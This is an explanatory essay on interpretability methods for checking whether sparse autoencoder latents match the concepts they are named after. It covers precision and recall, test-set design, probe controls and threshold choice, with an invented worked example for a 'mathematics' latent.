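# Do Learned Features Match the Scope of the Concepts They Stand For? How to Test a Feature and Measure the Mismatch

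## What it means for a feature to match a concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its main methods is to pick out internal units, called features, and name each one after a concept people understand, such as "mathematics" or "Arabic script". The name implies that the feature responds to all the inputs the concept covers (the concept's scope) and to no others. But a feature can fit its name on the few examples a researcher checked and still respond to only part of the concept, or to many inputs outside it.

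### Activations and superposition

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. The numbers at a layer are its activations, and a neuron is one position in the list. A language model computes such a list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in activation space. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron.

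Single neurons rarely match single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction, which is added to the activations when the concept is present. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If the directions can overlap slightly, a network can therefore represent far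 more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network that does this cannot give each concept its own neuron.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct strength for all three concepts. But if all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as when no concept is present. So the scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in small networks trained to store five artificial features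 in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When features were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition by themselves. If a model represents two concepts as perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap.

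### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the larger one. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a value for each of d units, called latents:

$$a_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, d.$$

The weights w_i and the bias b_i come from training. A latent is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, one direction v_i per latent, plus a constant c:

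$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i(x)\, v_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average over a very large sample of activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i(x)\, \lVert v_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of v_i in the penalty. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to match.

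Two settings, width and L0, matter throughout. Width, written d, is the number of latents, and it limits how many different directions the autoencoder can have. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A larger λ lowers L0. A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents, so k caps L0. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token. Roughly 65% of the latents in the widest autoencoder never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so nominal width can overstate how many latents are in use.

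The training loss contains no concept labels. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, so any latent that fires only on mathematics is a by-product. This is the basic reason to test latents instead of trusting their names.

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with the concept. The researcher labels a set of inputs as inside or outside it, then fits a direction w and a constant b so that w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, is positive for the inside examples and negative for the outside ones. The probe serves as a reference for what the activations contain. If a probe separates mathematical text from other text and no latent does, the activations contain the information but the autoencoder has no latent dedicated to it.

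A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also score poorly when the concept is present. Shi and colleagues consider two independent concepts stored on a single line in opposite directions, so that the activation is the first minus the second. No linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either concept. But a readout that takes positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second explains about 99% of the variance when each concept is present on 1% of inputs.

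### The comparison

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a match in terms of sets. Let C be the set of inputs to which the concept applies, and F the set of inputs on which the feature fires. The feature matches the concept to the extent that C and F coincide. This definition identifies a concept with its instances, which some philosophers dispute (a Platonist would say that the concept exists apart from them). But it fits practice, because researchers name latents by looking at the inputs that activate them.

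Two ratios describe the overlap:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|C|}.$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall within the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the feature fires. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are mathematical. A feature that fires on 800 texts, 720 of them mathematical, has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72. Both ratios are needed, because a feature that fires on all 10,000 texts has perfect recall, and one that fires only on a single mathematical text has perfect precision.

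Bricken and colleagues check the same two things, which they call specificity and sensitivity. "Sensitivity" can also mean, more narrowly, how often a feature fires on new inputs that resemble those known to activate it.

Latents take graded values, so the set F depends on the cut-off chosen for firing. Zero is the obvious choice, but not always the best one. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounted for 81% of all tokens on which the latent was active, 25% of those that barely activated it, and 98% of those with an activation above 5. The same latent can therefore look like a mediocre detector or an excellent one, depending on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off shrinks F, so recall can only fall or stay the same.

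Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. This did not concern them much, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's output. That is a fair reason to ignore weak activations when steering the model. It is less persuasive when using the latent as a detector, since discarding weak activations may also discard real instances of the concept. A precision figure needs to be reported with its activation cut-off, and preferably with the recall at that cut-off.

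### How a feature can fail to match

This example uses the 10,000 texts above, with "mathematics" as the concept and algebra and geometry as two of its children (narrower concepts that imply it). We distinguish six outcomes.

- The feature matches. It fires on nearly all of the 1,000 mathematical texts and on little else, so precision and recall are both close to 1.
- The feature is too narrow. A latent labelled "mathematics" fires only on algebra, which gives perfect precision and a recall of 0.4.
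- The feature is too broad. It fires on all of the mathematics and also on 1,000 physics texts, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Where one latent represents several distinct concepts, the term is merging.
- The feature is general but has exceptions. It fires across mathematics except on geometry, where a narrower latent carries the general direction in its place. Recall is 0.7, and the name for this is absorption.
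- Several features divide the concept. One latent fires on algebra, another on geometry and a third on the remainder, an outcome known as splitting. Each has low recall, and together they cover everything.
- The concept has no feature. No latent, and no small group of latents, follows mathematics much better than chance.

Precision and recall for one latent are not enough to tell which of these has occurred. The algebra latent in the divided case has exactly the same scores as the latent that is too narrow, and the two cases differ only in whether other latents cover geometry and the rest of mathematics. A recall of 0.7 could come from misses scattered across all of mathematics or from never firing on one branch. We have to check where the latent misses and which other latents fire there. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire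 on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those five places.

### Why the top examples are not enough

Researchers commonly name a latent by listing the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Templeton and colleagues display examples drawn from each latent's top 20. Such a list is good evidence of what activates the latent strongly, but every input on it belongs to F by construction. It contains nothing from the part of C that lies outside F, so it gives no information about recall. The latent that fires on all of mathematics and the one that doesn't fire on geometry could have the same top 20. The list also omits weak activations, where the Arabic latent's precision was worst.

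To find misses, one has to choose inputs based on the concept, without using the feature to select them. Templeton and colleagues report that this is hard to do rigorously, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way, and partly because a latent may stand for something more specific than its top examples suggest. They offer a spot check instead, showing that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages.

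Templeton and colleagues' study of a "code error" latent goes further. The latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function. These tests rule out several narrower labels, such as "Python typos" and "typos in code", and the broader label "typos". They do not show that the latent fires on all code errors, as the researchers acknowledge, and the researchers suspect that many latents stand for different kinds of error.

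### What depends on the answer

Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a feature among the uses of a good decomposition. Suppose a company watches a latent named "request for help with a weapon" and raises an alarm when it fires. At a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.6, 95% of the alarms are genuine, but 40% of the requests raise no alarm. Which requests it misses also matters, because if the latent never fires on one kind of weapon, anyone who discovers the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

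Explanations of a computation fail in a similar way. A researcher who traces an answer through the active latents, and finds the mathematics latent inactive on a geometry problem, may conclude that the model did not represent the problem as mathematical. That conclusion is false if a geometry latent carries the general mathematics direction on that problem. Switching off a concept's latent can also fail to remove the concept when other latents represent the rest of it.

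Some purposes require a less complete match than others. One precise latent is enough to show that a network represents deception at all, even if it misses many cases. Arguing that deception is absent because a latent did not fire requires high recall. Even a perfect match would not show that the network uses the feature to produce its output; only an intervention can test that. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, but they warn against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

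### Two readings of a mismatch

When C and F differ, the extraction method may be at fault. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every autoencoder design assumes concepts have a certain geometry and misses those that don't. With the encoder given above, each latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no single latent can isolate a concept whose activations are surrounded by those of other concepts. In synthetic data made of two-dimensional clusters, standard latents scored poorly on such a concept, while the researchers' own encoder, which measures distance from learned reference points, scored well. Because they had built the clusters themselves, they knew the concept was present and that the standard autoencoder had missed it. Zhang and colleagues show by proof and experiment that a single standard latent can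 pick out a concept exactly only when one flat boundary separates it from everything else, but that several latents together can sometimes pick out a concept that no single latent can. For a surrounded cluster in their synthetic data, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.405 with the best single latent to 0.887 when seven latents had to fire together.

Alternatively, the network may not divide its inputs as people do, in which case even a faithful method would produce latents that fit human concepts badly. How likely this seems depends on one's view of the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that all of a network's representations are directions, each with a single meaning that a person could state. If so, a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the model completely. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that many directions correspond to recognisable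 concepts, but it does not extend to the strong hypothesis, which even some researchers who work on sparse autoencoders doubt.

It is not always clear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, so it is unclear whether a network with separate directions for breeds has failed to represent dogs in a simple way. A network may also use intermediate quantities in its computation that correspond to nothing in the input, such as a counter that tracks progress through a procedure. Some knowledge may have no direction at all. For example, a chess program that picks a move by searching thousands of positions may have no unit that represents why the move is good. Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2022. They hesitated to define features as human-understandable properties because a system that predicts protein structure might discover a property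 nobody yet understands.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that latents more often come close to human concepts than match them. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using concepts such as "starts with the letter b". For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. It approximately matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers describe such latents as detecting roughly the letter near the start. They argue that calling a unit polysemantic describes the human vocabulary as much as the unit. They cite a recent proposal that the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars detects one shape common to cat faces and car fronts. The letter result doesn't establish whether a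 latent is mixing several concepts or detecting a single one that people have no word for, because the experiment compares latents with letters and not with what the network represents.

Shi and colleagues point out that if the network itself combines two correlated concepts, a latent that combines them describes the network correctly, however low its precision for either concept. If a linear probe finds a concept cleanly in activations where no latent does, the mismatch isn't due to missing information, although the network may still not treat the concept as a unit. Synthetic data with known true features allow a direct check of whether latents match those features, but it remains unclear how closely trained language models resemble such data.

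## Deciding what the concept covers and building the test set

Researchers using synthetic data know which inputs each true feature applies to, but for a trained language model they have to decide which inputs the concept covers. Precision and recall both depend on this set of inputs, C, so two researchers who define C differently will report different scores for the same latent, even if neither has made a mistake.

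### The inclusion rule

A concept is "the label of a set of things that have something in common", in a definition that Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* The label alone does not fix the set. Depending on the reader, "mathematics" could take in a biography of Euler, a restaurant bill or a calculation of the orbit of Mars. The researcher should settle such cases with a written inclusion rule before looking at any activations. For example:

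> A text is mathematical if its main purpose is to state, explain, prove or solve something about numbers, shapes, data or other mathematical objects. A text that only mentions mathematics, or uses it to reach a conclusion about something else, does not count.

This rule excludes the biography, the bill and the orbit. It includes a school exercise about sharing apples, because the apples only serve to set up a division problem. Someone else could reasonably choose a rule that includes the orbit, but whichever rule is used has to be explicit.

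A simple check is to have two people separately apply the rule to about a hundred texts. Their disagreements show where the wording is vague. Texts they still disagree on after the rule is revised should go into a separate group, because dropping them would make the test easier than the concept is to apply.

The rule must also specify whether the labels apply to tokens or to whole texts. Latents fire on tokens, and the token is the natural unit for a concept like "starts with S". But most tokens in a geometry proof are words like "the". If the labels apply to whole texts, the researcher must say when a latent counts as firing on a text, for instance when its value on at least one token exceeds the cut-off.

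### The level of detail

A latent that fires on all algebra and nothing else is a perfect match for "algebra" but a poor one for "mathematics". If the researcher chooses the label after seeing where the latent fires, almost any latent can pass the test, because some label will fit it. The researcher therefore has to set the concept's level of detail, or granularity, before looking at where the latent fires.

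Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a one-concept feature relative to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Suppose a layer has n concepts at the chosen level and the autoencoder has m latents. If m is smaller than n, either some concepts have no latent or some latents cover several concepts. If m is larger than n, either some latents never fire meaningfully or several latents stand for the same concept. Whether a concept has "split" therefore depends partly on the list of concepts, since twelve latents are too many for four branches of mathematics but could be exactly right for twelve narrower topics.

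The counting argument is limited because, even when m equals n, one latent can cover two concepts while two others share a third. It also assumes that a layer has a definite number of concepts at a given level of detail. Zhang and Wang concede that a researcher could infer the true set of concepts for a real language model only if the width were close to the true number and people could verify features at that level of detail. Both conditions are hard to establish. They check latents against known concepts only in synthetic data. For language models, they use indirect measures, including a score that treats latents separately according to their share of total activation.

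### Sampling the subtypes

A test set can follow the inclusion rule and still leave out much of the concept. To prevent this, the researcher lists the concept's subtypes and samples each one separately.

Grandien and colleagues count two relations between a child concept and its parent. The child can be a kind of the parent, as tennis is a kind of sport, or, more loosely, an aspect of it, as a tennis racket is an aspect of tennis. The first relation is safer for building a test set. Algebra is a kind of mathematics, so every algebra text is a positive example of mathematics, but a biography of Euler concerns only an aspect of mathematics and may contain no mathematics itself. Grandien and colleagues also note that a parent can occur in a generic form that matches none of its listed children. For mathematics, an essay on what counts as a proof is an example. The list needs a category for such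 texts, or the results do not extend to them.

Sampling each subtype separately matters because some are rarer than others. Suppose geometry makes up 3% of the mathematical text in a corpus. A random sample of 1,000 mathematical texts then contains about 30 on geometry, and a latent that fires on every text except those has a recall of about 0.97. If the test set instead has four equal groups, one of them geometry, the same latent has a recall of 0.75, and the scores by group show that it misses geometry. The 0.75 is better for judging whether the latent covers the concept, while 0.97 is the right figure for estimating how much of the corpus's mathematical text it would catch.

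Larger groups also give more precise estimates. An observed recall of 0.90 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 with 250 texts and about 0.11 with 30.

Within each subtype, the texts should not all depend on the same few words. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering language models, includes a prompt that tells a model to write text with elements related to a given concept while trying to avoid words from the concept's definition. Such texts help distinguish a latent for algebra from a latent for the word "equation". However, the prompt allows texts that are not fully coherent, so generated texts should only supplement natural ones.

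### Near-misses

A latent that fires on any text containing digits won't fire on most fiction, so if the negatives are mostly fiction, it will look like a precise detector of mathematics. Near-misses are negatives that share vocabulary, notation or topic with the concept but fall outside the inclusion rule.

The choice of test inputs can greatly affect the result. Zhang and colleagues studied a latent for the letter b that also fired on "getBean". A rule meant to describe that latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55, presumably because the held-out tokens contained too few of the cases that the rule got wrong.

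*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), a paper on testing language models, is the best guide to writing near-misses. It recommends listing the phenomena to test, then making small edits to existing test examples that change the correct label. One edit turns a hostile film review into a favourable one while keeping the director and much of the wording. A small edit preserves any accidental cues in the original, so a model that relies on them will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. For the concept of mathematics, "Prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even" could become "Check that the sum on the two invoices is right".

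Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could write roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. Gardner and colleagues advise writers not to look at the model's outputs while editing, because the examples would then reflect one model's quirks. Similarly, writers testing a latent should not see its activations. Gardner and colleagues also point out that such sets can reveal a mismatch but cannot confirm a match, since nobody can write every near-miss.

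For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. If a latent's value changes between the two images, that attribute is the likely cause. Text rarely allows this much control, because changing one word often changes the topic, tone and grammar too.

Near-misses are more useful when each is chosen to rule out a rival label. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) describes a task in which vision-language models infer a concept from one positive image and a few negatives. If the positive is a camel with a certain texture and pattern, the concept could be the shape, the texture or the pattern. A negative showing a rabbit with the same texture and pattern leaves only the shape. A rabbit that shares only the texture leaves both shape and pattern possible. The models scored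 at most 0.58 when given only the positive or only the negatives. For a supposed mathematics latent, the rival labels include "digits", "equations" and "words such as sum and angle", and the test set needs negatives that rule out each of them.

### A test set for "mathematics"

The following test set is an invented example. It has 1,000 positives in four equal groups and 1,000 negatives, most of them near-misses.

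| Group | Label | Texts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | inside | 250 | solving for an unknown, factoring polynomials |
| Geometry | inside | 250 | proofs about triangles, areas and angles |
| Arithmetic | inside | 250 | long division, fractions, exercises about sharing apples |
| Statistics | inside | 250 | explanations of averages, variance and sampling |
| Physics | outside | 250 | calculations of motion, heat and current |
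| Accounting | outside | 250 | invoices, balance sheets, tax returns |
| Borrowed vocabulary | outside | 250 | biographies of mathematicians, "a new angle on the story" |
| Unrelated text | outside | 250 | recipes, fiction, sports reports |

A latent for equations will fire on the physics texts, a latent for digits on the accounts, and a latent for particular words on the texts with borrowed vocabulary. The unrelated texts are easy negatives, so a latent that fires on many of them is probably active nearly everywhere.

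Some texts belong to two groups, such as a coordinate geometry problem that is also algebra. These texts should carry both tags or be left out of the per-group scores. The four branches leave out calculus, logic and much else, so a perfect score would support a claim only about these branches. Precision on this set will differ from precision in use because half of the set is mathematical, a far larger share than in ordinary text, and the negatives are unusually hard.

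### Drawing texts from several sources

If all the mathematics in a test set comes from textbooks and all the negatives come from newspapers, a latent for textbook prose will look like a latent for mathematics. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* shows how badly a single source can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer, one per neuron, and listed the ten sentences in a collection that most activated a given neuron.

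Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they were about characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, two researchers judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern often changed from one collection to another, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same rate as neurons. So a clear pattern among a neuron's top examples does not show that the neuron differs from a random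 direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy separate regions of activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Similar sentences also lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the top ten sentences are often similar for reasons unrelated to the direction. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

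Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections.

The study covers 25 neurons in one small model and uses one set of activations per sentence, so its percentages may not hold for sparse autoencoder latents, which fire on individual tokens. Its advice to use several datasets still applies. In the mathematics set, each group should draw on two or three sources, and some sources, such as a homework forum with questions on algebra and accounting, should supply both positives and negatives. Testing the latent on new domains is a separate, later step.

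### The linear probe as a reference

The researcher can use the labeled texts to train a linear probe on the activations that the autoencoder receives, then test it on held-out texts. If the best latent classifies 70% of the held-out texts correctly and the probe 95%, the activations contain information that the latent misses. If both are close to 50%, the concept may not be linearly readable at that layer, and the autoencoder is not necessarily at fault. The researcher can also use the same labeled texts for a k-sparse probe, which may use only k latents.

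Only a probe's score on held-out texts counts, because with enough dimensions a probe can fit its training set perfectly whatever the labels are. In n dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labelling of up to n + 1 points in general position, so 2,000-dimensional activations are enough to fit 1,500 training texts.

A common control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the results. On the mathematics set, a probe trained on shuffled labels should classify about half of the held-out texts correctly. A clearly higher average suggests a mistake in the procedure, such as tuning the probe on the test texts.

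When the labels apply to words, memorization is a greater danger because the same words occur in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which tag went with which word. They call the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy but made the probe much more able to memorize, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe as a reference.

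The control has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that was the least selective in this test but the most selective in others. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain the information needed to predict the tags even when the tags are random. If the activations identify each word, they contain what a probe needs to look up its tag.

A control with random labels does not reveal whether a probe has learned a correlate instead of the concept. If every mathematical text in the set contains digits and few negative examples do, a probe can score well by detecting digits. Its accuracy on shuffled labels will be near chance, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That conclusion is too strong in a case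 like this one.

To help test whether a probe relies on a suspected correlate, the researcher can train a control probe on labels shuffled within groups that share the correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this to probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probe trains on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average difference in AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which chance is 0.5, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. On the mathematics set, the groups could be texts with and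 without digits, or texts from the same source, as long as each group contains both labels.

Holding out a subtype guards against correlates nobody has thought of. The researcher trains the probe on algebra, arithmetic, statistics and the negatives, tests it on geometry, and repeats this for each branch. If the probe recognises geometry without being trained on it, it has learned something the branches share. That shared property could still be textbook prose, so the researcher also holds out a group of negatives, such as physics. Failure on geometry is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned a correlate that geometry lacks, or the network may represent geometry separately from the rest of mathematics. If a probe trained on all four branches does well on geometry, the information is present, but the network may have no single direction for mathematics in general.

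Even if a probe passes every control, the network may not use what the probe found. Similarly, Zhang and Wang say their criteria for latents are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on whether later layers use the feature.

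## Scoring one feature as a detector of the concept

A linear probe measures how well the activations separate mathematical texts from other texts. To measure how well a single latent separates them, the researcher picks a candidate latent and a threshold above which it is considered to fire, then counts its hits and false alarms on texts that were not used to make either choice.

### Choosing the latent

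An autoencoder can have thousands or millions of latents, so the researcher needs a systematic way to find the one closest to the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, train a probe for each concept and take the latent whose encoder weights point most nearly in the probe's direction. For encoder weights w_i and a probe direction p, the measure is cosine similarity:

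$$\cos(w_i, p) = \frac{w_i \cdot p}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The comparison with the probe uses the latent's encoder weights rather than its decoder direction, because only the encoder determines when the latent fires. The two can differ, as Bricken and colleagues found: latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights tilted away from each other, which helps keep each one from firing on the others' inputs. Cosine similarity ignores the latent's bias, so a latent can align well with the probe and still fire far too rarely.

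Another way is to train a probe that can use only one latent. This is the simplest case of k-sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for locating neurons that respond to a given property, such as text in French. An ordinary probe can use every neuron, so its success reveals little about where the information is. Limiting the probe to a few neurons helps locate the information and leaves the probe less capacity to memorize accidental patterns in the training data. The paper applied the method to over 100 properties in seven language models, and researchers now use it on latents too.

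The hard part is choosing which k units to use. With 16,000 latents there are about 128 million possible pairs, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly with k. Gurnee and colleagues could find the provably best set only for small k. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly discarded those with the smallest weights. A cruder method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. After choosing the neurons by any of these methods, they fitted a new probe to those neurons alone.

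Klotz and colleagues compute F1 for every latent on annotated images, without using a probe, and take the latent with the highest score. The choice of method may matter little when the concept has an obvious candidate. Chanin and colleagues tried both cosine similarity and one-latent probes and got nearly identical results, because one latent clearly stood out for most of their concepts.

With any of these methods, the selected feature's score will tend to be too high on the texts used to select it. Suppose 16,000 latents each fire at random on half of 100 texts, 50 of which are mathematical. The best latent will classify about 70 texts correctly by luck, but its accuracy on new texts will be about 50%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests on vision models by selecting units on 50 training images per category and scoring them on separate images.

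*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, starts from the latents instead. It pairs each latent with the true feature it matches best, then averages precision, recall and F1 over all latents. This is a reasonable way to measure how clean the latents are, but a true feature with no latent does not lower the average. Testing whether a particular concept has a latent therefore requires starting from the concept.

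### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule, which *SynthSAEBench* follows, counts any value above zero as firing. This is reasonable in that any positive value changes the reconstruction, but many latents fire weakly on unrelated inputs, as the Arabic-script latent does. The alternative is to try a range of thresholds on the texts used to choose the latent and keep the one with the best F1. A company that needs to limit false alarms might instead use the lowest threshold that reaches the precision it needs.

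Fitting a one-latent probe also sets a threshold. The probe predicts the concept when αa + β > 0, where a is the latent's value and α and β are fitted in training. If α is positive, this means a > −β/α. The fitted values depend on how training weighs false positives against false negatives. Gurnee and colleagues note that giving positive examples more weight favours recall over precision.

Text length affects the score if the labels apply to whole texts and a text counts as a detection when the latent exceeds the threshold on any token. A latent that fires wrongly on one token in 2,000, independently at each token, will fire on nearly 10% of 200-token texts and 39% of 1,000-token texts. The positives and negatives should therefore have similar lengths. Averaging the latent's values over the text reduces the problem but can dilute a strong response to a single equation. Averaging also loses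 detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averages over French sentences cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

The threshold also determines whether instances of the concept that activate the latent only weakly count as detected. In one of Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a latent for a general feature had a value of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone and 0.22 when a narrower feature occurred with it, although the general feature was equally strong in both cases. Both values count as detections at a threshold of zero, but only the first does at 0.5. Plotting the latent's values separately for each subtype would show the drop, which recall at either threshold would not.

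### The mathematics latent

Suppose the researcher has chosen a latent and a threshold using a separate set of texts, and now runs the latent on the 2,000 texts of the invented mathematics test set, with the following results.

| Group | Texts | Latent fires on | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 250 | 240 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Geometry | 250 | 235 | 0.94 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Arithmetic | 250 | 235 | 0.94 | 0.90–0.96 |
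| Statistics | 250 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.34–0.46 |
| All mathematics | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |
| All negatives | 1,000 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.07–0.11 |

Recall is 810/1,000, or 0.81. The latent fires on 900 texts in total, so precision is 810/900, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.81}{0.90 + 0.81} \approx 0.85.$$

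F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed share p̂ of n texts, with z = 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

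The Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual margin of error for proportions near 0 and 1. If the latent had fired on all 250 algebra texts, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 0.985 to 1.

The latent has an F1 of 0.85 but misses most of the statistics texts. If its misses were spread evenly across branches, it would fire on about 202 texts in each, give or take a dozen. It fired on only 100 of the statistics texts, far too few to be due to chance. Someone who uses this latent to monitor statistics texts will miss 60% of them, regardless of its overall recall.

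The researcher could relabel the latent "mathematics other than statistics". Recall then rises to 710/750, or 0.95, but the 100 statistics texts on which the latent fires become false positives, so precision falls to 710/900, or 0.79. F1 is 0.86, which hardly distinguishes the two labels, and neither label describes the latent well. The researcher should compare the 100 detected statistics texts with the 150 missed ones. If the detected ones all contain equations, for instance, "text with equations" becomes a hypothesis to test on fresh texts. The researcher could also check the probe's recall on the same statistics texts, because if it is high, another latent may carry the information that this one misses.

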